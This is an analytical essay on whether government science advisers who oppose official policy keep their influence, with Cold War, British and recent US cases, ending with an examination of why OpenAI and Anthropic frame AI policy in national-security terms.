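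It does count against the no-effect version. Greene (2015), in *Captive of a Scientific-Technological Elite*, argues that an elite within the administration monopolised technical conclusions and so inhibited the President. If that is right, Strauss and Teller influenced a president who leaned the other way, and the new committee gained influence by breaking their monopoly. By 1958 Teller feared that if he wrote to Eisenhower, the White House staff would pass the letter to Killian and the President would see only a brief, disparaging version. Teller still had the support of the Commission and its laboratories, so losing one patron did not end his career as an adviser.

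The careers of four leading advisers suggest that presidents wanted help with their main aims but did not demand agreement on everything. Before Kistiakowsky was sworn in, Eisenhower told him that a test ban was a priority. Killian, whom Kistiakowsky replaced in 1959, stayed on the committee. Kennedy also wanted a test ban, and he chose Jerome Wiesner, who did too. Kennedy rejected the committee's advice that sending people to the Moon would cost too much, but Wiesner kept his post until 1964. Herbert York became the Pentagon's head of research under Eisenhower even though he had directed the weapons laboratory at Livermore, where opposition to a test ban was strong.

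On spending, too, the committee did more than repeat Eisenhower's wishes. Its panels advised him to drop the Jupiter missile in favour of a similar one, and reported that nobody could yet build a nuclear-powered aircraft that met the Air Force's requirements. But they called for faster work on missile warning and opposed cancelling the expensive Titan missile. An earlier panel, whose findings reached Eisenhower a month after Sputnik, had urged building fallout shelters on an enormous scale. He thought its picture of Soviet strength relied on flawed intelligence, and played it down.

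### The same doubts under Johnson and Nixon

Missile defence is a better test, because the scientists still doubted it after Eisenhower, who had welcomed their doubts, left office. They were enthusiastic at first. At the October 1957 meeting, Rabi's committee wanted to start at once on a defence for American bomber bases that would exploit the supposed weakness in Soviet warheads. A panel under Wiesner then found the problem extremely difficult. An attacker could send decoys with the real warheads, and nuclear explosions at high altitude might disrupt the defence. By February 1959 the panel thought that, until at least 1965, dispersing, concealing and hardening the threatened forces would be cheaper and more reliable than missile defence. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower* on the subject, Killian says that Nike-Zeus, the Army's planned system, could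 not become a factor before 1964 or 1965, and Eisenhower never deployed it.

By 1967 the Joint Chiefs and many members of Congress were pressing President Johnson to build a newer missile defence system. In January he brought together the past and present White House science advisers and heads of Pentagon research, including Killian, Kistiakowsky, Wiesner and York. By York's later account, all of them said that a defence of the population against a Soviet attack would not work and that the country should not build it. Defense Secretary McNamara agreed. That September he announced a smaller system, Sentinel, to defend against the few missiles China might one day have. The scientists may have helped to stop the large system, though McNamara's opposition probably mattered more, and they did not prevent the small one.

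Some of them then made their case in public. In March 1968 Bethe and Richard Garwin, an IBM physicist who had served on the science committee, argued in *Scientific American* that a missile defence of the population would be futile. According to *The Advisor's Dilemma*, the Defense Department cleared the article only because the two men insisted. In 1969 Nixon redesigned Sentinel to protect missile bases and renamed it Safeguard. His officials still wanted the scientists' authority. Deputy Defense Secretary David Packard cited the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky in support of the system, and the Pentagon's research chief, John Foster, misrepresented confidential advice from two others, Sidney Drell and Marvin Goldberger. All three scientists objected publicly. A Senate amendment to stop Safeguard failed that August on a tied vote.

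The scientists gave much the same advice in 1969 as in 1959, but it had become less useful to the White House. It had helped Eisenhower resist an expensive weapon that the Army wanted, whereas it threatened Nixon's own programme.

### Garwin and the supersonic transport

In 1969 the White House science office asked a panel under Garwin to review the supersonic transport, an airliner that Boeing was developing mostly with federal money. The panel recommended that the government stop paying for it. The White House kept the report secret, and Nixon asked Congress for more money.

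In 1970 committees of Congress invited Garwin to testify. Using public information, he told them that the aircraft would be extremely loud at take-off, which would harm life in cities, and that technical setbacks had compromised its design. He did not disclose the report or directly contradict the administration's statements. The public critic was Garwin, an ordinary member of the science committee, and not its chairman, whom Rigden describes as publicly denouncing the aircraft.

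Congress ended the funding in March 1971, and the government released the report that August after a lawsuit. Environmental groups and worries about cost also helped defeat the project. Garwin's testimony mattered because Congress had its own power over the budget, had its own reasons to listen, and could consult him even though the President could withhold the report he had written.

Garwin openly opposed a project that Nixon wanted, but Nixon did not remove him from the science committee. He kept his seat for two more years, until his term ended in 1972, and other parts of the government went on consulting him for decades. His case is evidence against the requirement version as a strict rule, at least for individuals.

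### Why Nixon abolished the committee

In January 1973, shortly after winning re-election, Nixon abolished the committee, along with the science adviser's post and the office that supported both. Bridger attributes this to a handful of advisers' public opposition to missile defence and the supersonic transport, and Rigden names the same two disputes as the breaking point.

Public dissent was probably the main reason Nixon abolished the advisory system, but the timing doesn't fit that explanation well. Garwin had testified more than two years earlier, Congress had already ended the supersonic transport, and Nixon had signed a treaty limiting missile defences in 1972. To silence particular critics, he could have replaced them as their terms ran out. Abolishing the whole system also dismissed advisers who had supported him or kept quiet, including his science adviser, Edward David, who had not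 joined the public opposition.

Nixon was also cutting the White House staff. The reorganisation plan that abolished the science office also abolished the Office of Emergency Preparedness and the National Aeronautics and Space Council, neither of which had led opposition to his policies. Cost-cutting can explain why he wanted fewer offices, but not why he thought he could do without this one, since he kept others that he found useful.

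The Vietnam War had led protesters at universities to attack professors who advised the government, and had led Nixon's officials to distrust the universities those professors came from. Bridger describes the older scientists as under attack from both the left and the right. The officials' distrust is hard to separate from their response to the scientists' advice on weapons and aircraft, because it made them more likely to take a technical objection for political hostility, and some of the scientists did oppose the administration's wider aims.

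The committee was in decline before Nixon took office. Rigden dates the decline to the years after Kennedy's death, when specialists from medicine, industry and the social sciences joined the physicists. David Beckler, who had served on the committee's staff, thought it had changed from a team into a collection of individual experts. On this view, the committee was already less useful to presidents when some of its members began to oppose them in public, and Nixon lost less by closing it than Eisenhower would have. The evidence supports the advantage version of the claim, that dissent made the committee easier to give up, but not the requirement version, under which Nixon must have acted because of the dissent alone.

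Nixon gave the science adviser's duties to the director of the National Science Foundation, who also had a large agency to run. Bridger writes that later channels of advice were weaker and relied more on people with military and industrial backgrounds, and that officials often expected these advisers to rubber-stamp decisions.

In May 1976 Congress created the Office of Science and Technology Policy in the White House, with President Ford's support. Nixon had removed one source of advice, but the government still needed advice and Congress still wanted someone to provide it. The new office had its own statute, which made it harder for a later president to abolish. The law did not require presidents to take the director's advice, and Rigden judges that presidents from Carter to George W. Bush largely isolated their science advisers.

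## What has let some advisers oppose a government and stay?

Several advisers, including Garwin, have opposed a government's plans and gone on advising it, while others lost their place over a single lecture. Those who stayed usually had at least one of four protections: a second patron, a skill the government couldn't easily replace, a habit of criticising only the government's means and doing so in private, or a law that limited the government's power to drop them. Many had several at once, so the best evidence comes from comparing them with advisers who lacked one of the protections.

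### A second patron

The Pentagon has twice dropped JASON, the group of academic scientists whose 1966 report opposed the bombing of North Vietnam, and both times another office took it on.

JASON, a group that advises the US Defense Department on science, chooses its own members. The department picks its other scientific advisers itself, often from the defence industry (Finkbeiner, 2011, *JASON past, present, and future*). In 2002 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which supplied nearly half of JASON's budget, told the group to admit three particular people. JASON replied that they did not meet its standards, and DARPA ended its relationship with the group after some forty years.

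At the time, according to the Nautilus Institute, a research group, JASON received $1.5 million a year from the Defense Department and $2.25 million from the Energy Department and other agencies. The money from outside the Defense Department also came through DARPA's contract, so it could not save JASON when that contract ended in March. In June, JASON signed a new contract with the office that supervised DARPA, which was also part of the Defense Department. The quarrel was about who chose JASON's members, not about any advice they had given, so it is only indirect evidence that a second patron protects dissent.

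In April 2019 the Pentagon cancelled the contract again, for reasons that FAS, the Federation of American Scientists, described as obscure even to insiders. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that maintains nuclear warheads, had studies under way with JASON. It offered the group a replacement contract on 25 April, according to Physics World. ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA Awards MITRE Corp. $5M Contract for JASON Studies* (2019) put the contract at $5 million for three studies over eight months. In December, Congress directed the Pentagon to make a new arrangement with the group, FAS (2019) reported. When the Pentagon requested no money for it, the House of Representatives added $3 million, according to FAS.

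JASON has also survived giving unwelcome advice. The George W. Bush administration wanted a new bomb, the Reliable Replacement Warhead, and Finkbeiner credits a JASON study with helping to stop it. Congress controlled the project's funding. It has also sometimes refused to renew a weapons programme until JASON has reviewed it. An administration that dropped JASON would have had to explain itself to Congress.

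A March 2026 study by JASON is a less clear case. The NNSA wants to build factories for plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear warheads, at an expected cost of more than $30 billion. Congress ordered JASON to review how the existing pits are ageing. JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026) reports that the plutonium appears to be ageing slowly, and that the changes seen so far do not cast doubt on present weapons. Spaulding and Asplund (2026), in *The US government’s dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*, write that the NNSA at first withheld the unclassified summary, then released it. Congress could commission advice that the NNSA had little wish to hear, but the NNSA still controlled when the public saw it.

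The scientists did not oppose the factories, however. They recommended establishing the capacity to make pits in case ageing became a problem later. Fretwell (2026) reported in *Once secret report on atomic weapons production released as greens fight plans* that opponents of the factories said the study supported their case, and that the agency disagreed.

In 2026, seven years after cancelling the contract for JASON, the Pentagon was planning for the group to continue. JASON had about 70 members by then, and the Pentagon's contract with MITRE, the non-profit company that manages the group, was due to expire on 27 August. A notice from that May, copied in HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*, invited universities' research centres and similar bodies to take over the work. The Pentagon said it was excluding ordinary companies because it needed unbiased research.

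The White House science committee had only the President to rely on, and nobody rescued it when Nixon closed it. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment is a closer comparison. In 1984, a year after President Reagan proposed a near-perfect missile defence, the office published a paper that called the prospect of one too remote to guide national policy. The office refused the Pentagon's request to withdraw the paper, and Reagan could do little about this because the office worked for Congress. It had no other patron when a new Republican majority in Congress closed it in 1995, mainly to save money.

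The evidence for this protection is moderate. JASON survived crises in 2002 and 2019 because another office wanted to keep using it, but unwelcome advice did not clearly cause either crisis.

### A skill the government can't replace

In April 1950, less than three months after Truman publicly announced his decision to pursue the hydrogen bomb, Hans Bethe openly opposed this settled policy by arguing against the weapon in *Scientific American*. The Atomic Energy Commission had about 3,000 copies burned because it said the article gave away secrets. Bethe kept his clearance, and he helped Los Alamos develop the bomb after the Korean War began and Teller and Ulam found a workable design.

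Few people could do the calculations Bethe could, and Los Alamos wanted him whatever he thought of the weapon. He remained a consultant there into old age while opposing missile defence under several presidents. In 1995, at 89, he called on scientists everywhere to stop work on new nuclear weapons.

Garwin had similar standing. In 1951, aged 23, he turned Teller and Ulam's idea into a design for its first full-scale test. In 1998, after thirty years of criticising missile defence, he served on a commission that Congress had set up under Donald Rumsfeld to assess the missile threat. He joined its unanimous finding that a hostile country could build a long-range missile within about five years of deciding to. He objected publicly when supporters of missile defence used the finding to argue for their plans.

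The scarcity of weapons designers explains the early part of these careers better than the later part. By the 1990s the weapons laboratories had trained generations of designers and no longer depended on either man. Garwin also had a salary from IBM and a place in JASON, so he did not depend on any one government post. By then both men had reputations that made their support valuable to officials, and their opposition damaging, on subjects far from bomb design.

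The career of the physicist Andrei Sakharov, a leading designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, is a clearer test because he had a single patron and no courts or free press to protect him. In July 1961 he passed Nikita Khrushchev a note opposing the resumption of nuclear tests, which Khrushchev had already decided to resume. By Sakharov's account in his *Memoirs* (1990), Khrushchev rebuked him at length in front of his colleagues and told him to leave politics to politicians. Sakharov kept his post and worked on the largest bomb ever exploded, which the Soviet Union tested that October. The next year the government gave him its highest civilian honour for the third time.

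In 1967 Andrei Sakharov wrote privately to the Soviet leadership in defence of arrested dissidents. He lost his post as a department head and much of his pay, but he kept working at the secret weapons centre. In 1968 he let an essay on peaceful coexistence and intellectual freedom circulate in typescript. After *The New York Times* printed it in July, officials barred him from the centre, which ended his weapons career.

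By the time Sakharov lost his post, he had moved from private advice about weapons to public criticism of the political system, and the Soviet Union had a second weapons laboratory and many younger designers. Either change could have led to his removal, and we can't tell from his career alone which one did. But in 1961 he opposed his only patron to his face on a decision already made, and he most likely kept his post then because of his skill.

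Pyotr Kapitsa, an equally distinguished Soviet physicist, lacked that protection. In 1945 he sat on the committee that supervised the atomic bomb project. He wrote to Stalin, complaining about the committee's head, the secret police chief Lavrentiy Beria, and objecting to following the American design. Kapitsa specialized mainly in low-temperature physics, and others could build the bomb without him. Stalin let him leave the project and in 1946 removed him from the institute he had founded. The comparison is imperfect, since Stalin was more dangerous than Khrushchev and Kapitsa had attacked a powerful man by name.

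Oppenheimer's loss of his security clearance in 1954 fits the same pattern, because by then other people were designing the weapons. The evidence that scarce skill lets advisers oppose a government and stay is moderate, and it is strongest for the years when a weapon is new and few people understand it.

### Quiet criticism of means

In the spring of 1966 some members of JASON heard a senior officer say at a party that it might be a good idea "to toss in a nuke from time to time" in Vietnam. Dyson (2003) recalled in *What is JASON?* that nobody could tell whether the officer was joking. Freeman Dyson and three colleagues, including the physicist Steven Weinberg, decided to study what would happen if the United States did it.

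The scientists based their argument almost entirely on military consequences. North Vietnamese and guerrilla forces offered few good targets for nuclear weapons, while American forces were concentrated in large bases and ports. The scientists calculated that about 100 weapons of 10 kilotons each, used together against 70 American target areas, would essentially destroy the ability of the United States to fight in Vietnam. They argued that the United States would gain no decisive advantage even if it were the only side to use such weapons, and that it would lose far more if the other side obtained some.

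The scientists left ethics out on purpose. Weinberg, in *What is JASON?*, explained that moral objections would have cast doubt on their impartiality, and that readers would have thought themselves just as able to judge moral questions. He insisted that the analysis was honest, but admitted that he had expected its conclusions and would not have helped write it if he hadn't. His account is direct evidence of the kind of adaptation Rubinson describes, but these scientists adapted voluntarily, since no official had told them to omit anything.

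The study was less purely military than Weinberg remembered. In passages in the Nautilus Institute's *Key Quotes from Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia*, the scientists also warned that the political effects of using nuclear weapons first would be "uniformly bad and could be catastrophic". They could present even this as advice about means, because a government that wanted to win the war and keep its allies would care about those effects.

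Nobody knows whether the study changed anything. Dyson remembered no official reaction, and Weinberg never learned of any effect. Seymour Deitchman, a defence analyst who worked with JASON that summer, was more hopeful in *An Insider's Account*. He recalled that Defense Secretary McNamara had read the scientists' work before they briefed him. He also recalled that he had often heard talk of using nuclear weapons, and that it had stopped by the time he returned to the Pentagon that autumn. But he was speaking nearly forty years later, and his interviewer pointed out that in February 1968 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs asked for a study of nuclear options at the besieged base of Khe Sanh.

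JASON kept its advisory role after the study, but this is weak evidence that advisers can oppose a government and stay. Some officers liked the idea of using nuclear weapons in Vietnam, but it was not a settled aim, and McNamara may well have welcomed arguments against it.

Three British scientists disagreed with their governments about nuclear weapons, with very different results. Patrick Blackett, a physicist and former naval officer, had helped found the scientific study of military operations during the war. He sat on the government's advisory committee on atomic energy, and in November 1945 he wrote a secret paper arguing that Britain should not build an atomic bomb. Margaret Gowing's official history, *Independence and Deterrence* (1974), records that the Prime Minister, Clement Attlee, dismissed him as a layman in political and military matters. Blackett tried again in 1947 and failed.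 In 1948 he published a book criticising Western atomic policy, and governments did not consult him on defence for about sixteen years.

Henry Tizard had promoted radar before the war and became the chief scientific adviser on defence after it. In January 1947 a small group of ministers decided, without consulting him, to build an atomic bomb. In 1949 he argued inside the government that Britain should give up the project and rely on the United States. "We are not a Great Power and never will be again," he wrote. Ministers ignored him, but he kept his post until he retired in 1952, the year Britain tested its bomb.

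Solly Zuckerman, a zoologist who had studied the effects of bombing, became chief scientific adviser to the Ministry of Defence in 1960. He argued that NATO could not sensibly plan to fight with battlefield nuclear weapons, because war games suggested that the weapons would devastate the country they were meant to defend. Many NATO commanders disagreed. Zuckerman served Conservative and Labour governments and advised the whole government from 1964 until 1971.

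Zuckerman accepted the goal of defending Western Europe and attacked one way of reaching it, whereas Blackett and Tizard opposed the bomb itself. That may explain why he had the best career of the three as an official adviser. He was also useful to Prime Minister Harold Macmillan, who wanted a nuclear test ban. Zuckerman supported a ban and went to Moscow with the British negotiators in 1963. Like Eisenhower's scientists, he opposed the military more than he opposed the head of the government.

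Tizard's career is evidence against the requirement version of the claim, since he opposed a settled aim and kept his post for three more years. His advice on the bomb had no visible effect, which fits the no-effect version. Privacy can't fully explain why he stayed and Blackett didn't, because Blackett's first two papers were secret too. Tizard was a trusted organiser whose committee dealt with many other subjects. Blackett was well known for his left-wing views and wanted Britain to stay neutral between the United States and the Soviet Union.

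Blackett returned as a government adviser after Labour won the 1964 election under Harold Wilson, whom he had advised in opposition. He joined the new Ministry of Technology and advised on industry and computers, while Wilson's government kept the nuclear weapons he had opposed. Earlier, when his opposition to the bomb had excluded him from defence, he had still sat on the board of the National Research Development Corporation, a state body that helped to bring inventions to market.

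There is moderate British evidence that advisers could oppose a government and stay if they confined their advice to means. The British evidence that keeping advice private helped them stay is weak, but a later dispute over drugs supports this better.

### The protection of law

In 2008 Britain's Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs recommended keeping cannabis in class C, the lowest of the three legal classes. The government overruled the council and moved cannabis to class B, but no member lost their place for giving the advice. David Nutt, a psychopharmacologist, became the council's chairman soon afterwards. In a lecture in July 2009 he criticised the move to class B and said that alcohol and tobacco did more harm than cannabis, LSD or ecstasy. A think tank published the lecture in October, and within days the Home Secretary, Alan Johnson, dismissed Nutt.

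The council had already formally told ministers most of what Nutt said. Johnson objected that Nutt could not advise the government and campaign against its policy at the same time. The government had tolerated much the same view in an official report but punished it in a public lecture, which raises the evidence that private criticism protects advisers from weak to moderate. The council's report was also public, so the protection came more from using the official channel than from secrecy.

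The Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 required ministers to consult the council before they changed a drug's class, but they could still replace its members, including the chairman. Five members resigned in the weeks after Nutt's dismissal, and he went on to found an independent committee on drugs.

In March 2010 the government published its *Principles of Scientific Advice to Government*. Under these, advisers may speak publicly about their advice even when it conflicts with policy, and ministers should respect their academic freedom. But both sides must avoid undermining "mutual trust", and ministers could use that phrase to justify dismissing a critic. The principles are not a statute, and a wronged adviser would find them hard to enforce. In 2011 Parliament weakened the council's legal protection by repealing the requirement that its members include people from particular scientific professions.

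The council has since disagreed with ministers and survived. It advised against banning the stimulant khat in 2013 and against controlling nitrous oxide under the 1971 Act in 2023, and the government banned both. The members kept their access but had no influence on either outcome.

American law gave even less protection to the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which recommends vaccines to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Insurers generally have to cover the vaccines on the resulting list. On 9 June 2025 the Health Secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., removed all 17 members. He accused the committee of conflicts of interest and said that replacing every member would restore public trust. Two days later he named eight replacements, several of whom had criticised Covid vaccines or pandemic policy.

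Kennedy had campaigned against vaccines for years before taking office, so his aims are known independently of whom he removed. The members he removed were giving their usual advice, but the administration had changed, as it had for Oppenheimer in 1953, and that advice no longer suited it. Members served staggered terms, and Kennedy's department complained that without the removals the administration could not have appointed a majority until 2028. Staggered terms protect advisers only if officials have to wait for them to end. Officials did wait for the terms to end on the committee that opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949.

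The American Academy of Pediatrics and other groups sued under the law on administrative procedure, which lets courts set aside arbitrary decisions by agencies. In March 2026 they won a preliminary order blocking Kennedy's appointees from serving, according to Techdirt's *U.S. District Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Against RFK, HHS* (2026). Raymond (2026) reports in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* that the government appealed. Its lawyer told the court on 6 October that the order was preventing the committee from meeting and that any new appointments might be blocked too. The appeal judges also had doubts, and one said he could not tell what authority the order rested on, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*.

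Sixteen months after the removals, the lawsuit had stopped Kennedy from using the advisers he preferred, but it had not put the original 17 back to work. That could still deter a government from replacing a committee, since it may end up with none, but it does little to reassure an individual adviser who is thinking of objecting.

In 2017 the Environmental Protection Agency barred scientists who held its research grants from sitting on its advisory committees, and in 2020 federal courts ruled against the policy. In 2021 a new administrator, Michael Regan, dismissed every member of two of the agency's main science committees, most of them appointed under President Trump. The courts could stop the agency from excluding a whole class of scientists without a good reason, but committee members had no secure tenure under either party.

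There is moderate evidence that law protects advisory bodies, but only weak evidence that it protects individual dissenters, except where they have fixed terms that officials must respect.

### Has anyone counted?

Researchers have published few systematic studies of who leaves government advisory committees. But in 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared the membership of the Environmental Protection Agency's twenty-odd advisory committees before and after the change of president in January 2017. On one of these, the Science Advisory Board, the share of members who worked at universities fell by more than 20 percentage points.

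That large change followed a change of administration, as the theory of selection predicts. But the auditors counted advisers by employer, which doesn't show whether they agreed with the new administration. The ban on grant holders also mostly affected university scientists, so the count can't separate the effect of that rule from any preference for favorable advice.

Members of the vaccine committee vote in public, so a researcher could record each one's opinions. But Kennedy removed them all, whatever they had said, so it is impossible to compare how often supporters and opponents kept their seats. That comparison is also impossible for the White House committee that Nixon abolished.

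A proper test would need committees that record votes and lose members gradually, such as those that advise the Food and Drug Administration on new medicines. Researchers could compare the reappointment rates of members whose votes matched the agency's later decisions with those of members whose votes didn't. If the agency reappointed 80% of the first group and 60% of the second, researchers would need about 80 members in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of significance. Those 160 or so members would fill more than nine committees the size of the vaccine panel. Researchers would also have to exclude members who had declined to serve again or had reached a legal limit on their terms.

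## Why do safety-focused AI developers argue in terms of national security?

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and Anthropic are both safety-focused developers. When they address the US government, they mostly present AI policy as a matter of military strength and rivalry with China, which is called national-security framing. They may believe it, or they may have learned what officials like to hear. They have published much of their advice, unlike most Cold War physicists, so anyone can compare its dates and wording with the government's policy.

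### What the companies said and did before 2026

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's rules for users banned "military and warfare" uses of its models. The company then deleted the phrase but kept a ban on developing weapons, a change first reported by The Intercept (2024). According to NBC San Diego, OpenAI made the change as it was starting to work with the Defense Department on cybersecurity tools. In July 2024 its chief executive, Sam Altman, described a race between democratic and authoritarian visions of AI in *The Washington Post*. GZERO Media (2024) found his proposals more detailed than before, and detected an undertone that the US government should trust the industry to regulate itself.

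Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out a fuller plan in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay. Under his "entente strategy", a coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, develop AI quickly, and keep chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. Amodei compared this offer to Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace". He hoped that even the coalition's rivals would eventually find it better to accept the offer than to compete.

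On 24 October President Biden issued a memorandum on AI and national security. OpenAI (2024) welcomed it the same day and said that democracies should keep the lead in developing AI. It also said that its rules forbade using its technology to harm people, destroy property or develop weapons.

Both companies then partnered with defence contractors. In November Anthropic agreed to supply its Claude models to American intelligence and defence agencies through Palantir, a data-analysis company with many military contracts. On 4 December OpenAI and Anduril, which makes military drones and software, announced a project to defend against hostile drones. They planned to train OpenAI's models on Anduril's data about drone threats, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024). The announcement, reproduced in ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership*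 (2024), described the aim as protecting American and allied personnel. A system that helps to shoot down drones helps to destroy property, so OpenAI presumably read its rule, restated six weeks earlier, as allowing defence.

In June 2025 Anthropic announced a set of models for classified work. It said that it had designed them around feedback from government customers, and that agencies at the highest level of national security were already using them (*Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, 2025). On 14 July the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts with leading AI companies. The companies were Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, and each contract was worth up to $200 million (Washington Times, 2025).

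### Conviction, adaptation or selection?

The leaders of these companies may think that an authoritarian government with powerful AI is one of the dangers they set out to prevent. Or they may have adapted their arguments to suit the government that pays and consults them. Or the government may have selected companies that already argued in terms of national security. Each explanation predicts different answers to three questions.

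| | Conviction | Adaptation | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the company hold the position before the government did? | Yes | No | Yes, if the government chose it for that |
| Would it keep the position at a cost? | Yes | Only if access were worth more | Yes, though it might then lose access |
| Would the position change with the administration? | No | Yes | No, but the favoured companies would change |

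More than one explanation can be true, since a sincere company may still choose its words to please officials.

The government described AI as a matter of national security before Anthropic did. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (Bowne, 2023) quotes the Pentagon's 2018 AI strategy, which warned that Chinese and Russian investment in AI threatened to erode American military advantages. In October 2022, the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. In July 2023, Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked the Senate to secure the chip supply chain. We would expect this order if Anthropic had adapted its arguments to the government's, but the company was founded only in 2021 and could hardly have spoken first. Its position on particular chips is better evidence, because it came to disagree with the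 administration about them.

### The dispute over chips for China

The argument centred on the H20, a chip Nvidia sold to China because it fell within American limits. Those limits mainly restricted raw computing speed, and the H20 is slow by that measure. But it moves data in and out of memory quickly, which matters most when a finished model generates text, because the chip must keep fetching the model's parameters. Newer models generate long chains of reasoning before they answer. Developers also train them by having them attempt problems many times and rewarding successes, so a chip that generates text quickly helps with training too.

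In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Amodei wrote that the US government should ban sales of H20 chips to China, which were then legal. He expected that building AI smarter than almost all humans would take millions of chips and would probably happen in 2026 or 2027. He thought well-enforced export controls would determine whether China could get that many. If it could, he argued, both China and the United States would have such AI, and China might gain a military lead by devoting more of its talent and industry to military uses. If it couldn't, only the United States and its allies would have it, and they might make their lead last because AI can help build better AI.

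In March, Anthropic (2025) repeated the request for H20 controls in its advice to the White House on a national AI Action Plan. In April, the Trump administration began to require a licence for H20 sales to China, which stopped the sales. Members of Congress had also been asking for similar controls, so the decision is weak evidence that Anthropic influenced it.

The administration reversed itself in July and said it would grant the licences. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, published later that month, praised most of the new plan but objected to the reversal. It argued that no Chinese chip matched the H20's memory bandwidth and that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, was struggling to produce enough chips. In December Trump said Nvidia could also sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip. The next month, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei compared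 such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing had made the missile casings.

Anthropic took its position on the H20 before the administration adopted it, and kept it after the administration abandoned it in July 2025. A company that was only repeating what officials wanted to hear would probably have dropped the subject then.

The evidence is mixed on whether Anthropic's position costs it money. Export controls reduce Nvidia's sales, but they cost Anthropic little directly and hold back its Chinese competitors. However, Anthropic stopped serving companies under Chinese control in 2025, and Amodei later said that cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party had cost it several hundred million dollars in revenue. Anthropic also risked offending Nvidia, an important supplier, when Amodei made the comparison with North Korea two months after Nvidia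 agreed, in November 2025, to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic.

Anthropic's motives don't show whether its advice was right. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress by pushing its engineers to do more with less computing power. Amodei replied that DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap models had prompted the debate, already had tens of thousands of chips. He thought the controls could never have stopped a quantity that small from reaching China, but could still stop millions.

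The dispute did not visibly harm Anthropic's access in 2025, and its Pentagon contract continued. The company had several of the protections that helped earlier dissenters. Its contract was with the Pentagon, while Commerce Department and White House officials decided which chips China could buy. Many members of Congress also wanted strict controls, so it had allies elsewhere in government. Anthropic was also arguing about means, since the Action Plan said that denying adversaries advanced computing was a matter of national security, and Anthropic argued that selling the H20 would defeat that aim. Solly Zuckerman took a similar position on NATO's battlefield nuclear weapons. The episode is evidence that a company can criticise a settled policy and keep a government contract, but weak evidence about what would happen if the company opposed the policy's goal.

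### What changed when the administration changed

Anthropic changed its wording more than its requests. Amodei's essay of October 2024 described a coalition of democracies. In its March 2025 submission, Anthropic opened by supporting "America's dominance and leadership", six weeks after a Trump executive order had made "global dominance" in AI official policy. It credited the chip restrictions to Trump's first term and said they had been "subsequently enhanced", without naming Biden, whose officials had written the main controls on AI chips. But Anthropic also asked Trump to keep the AI Safety Institute, a testing body set up under Biden, and to draw on Biden's 2024 memorandum when buying AI for national security. Oceanographers had adapted in much the same way when they "bluewashed" their proposals for the Navy.

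OpenAI's arguments changed more. In 2023, Altman asked the Senate for an agency to license the most powerful models. In October 2024, OpenAI praised the "essential guardrails" in Biden's memorandum and listed fairness and respect for human rights among its values. It then began its submission for the Action Plan with the sentence about dominance from Trump's order (Lehane, 2025). It described the Chinese Communist Party as "determined to overtake us by 2030" and asked the federal government to protect AI companies from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation.

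The two submissions also differed over the diffusion rule, a Biden regulation that sorted countries into three tiers and limited how many chips most of them could buy. Anthropic wanted it tighter because the rule let buyers in the middle tier order up to about 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth some $40 million, without a licence, and it feared that smugglers would exploit this. OpenAI wanted to keep the three tiers but move more countries into the top one and remove the caps on each country's computing power. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, which was closer to what OpenAI had asked for. OpenAI had a commercial interest in the result, since it announced a large data centre project in the United Arab Emirates that month.

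OpenAI dropped its military ban and began to write about democratic AI while Biden was president, so adapting to Trump doesn't fully explain its shift. Its rules on military use followed its work for the Pentagon under both parties. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), published in July, said that democracies should be able to use AI for defence in ways that preserve accountability and human judgement. In the accompanying principles, OpenAI described "an evolution in our approach" and attributed it to changes in AI's capabilities, in safeguards and in threats around the world. Those reasons are plausible, but they don't rule out that OpenAI was adapting to its largest potential defence customer, which wanted the same change in approach.

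Money alone probably doesn't explain why either company argued in terms of national security. Anthropic's two-year Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, about 2% of the company's annualized revenue of more than $5 billion in August 2025. Access to officials who decide on chips, energy and regulation was probably worth much more, and a company could adapt its language to protect that access even if it cared little about the contract.

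In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei supports supplying AI to the defence and intelligence agencies of democracies, but rules out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda. He also calls for great caution with fully autonomous weapons, because one person or a handful might command a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. Those limits are hard to explain as an effort to please the Pentagon, and Anthropic's contract broke down in 2026 when the company refused the military's terms. But Anthropic had strengthened the case against letting a supplier set limits when it urged the government in March 2025 to treat powerful AI as "a critical national asset". Officials who accept that description are unlikely to want a private company deciding how they may use it.

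### Did the Pentagon choose companies that talk this way?

The Pentagon's contracts in July 2025 give little evidence that it chose companies for their opinions. It set the same contract ceiling for four companies whose public positions differed. Anthropic had been asking for stricter chip controls and government testing of models, while OpenAI had asked for relief from state laws. Musk had quarrelled publicly with Trump only weeks before xAI received its contract. All four were among the few American companies building the most capable models, and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) gave that as its reason for working with them.

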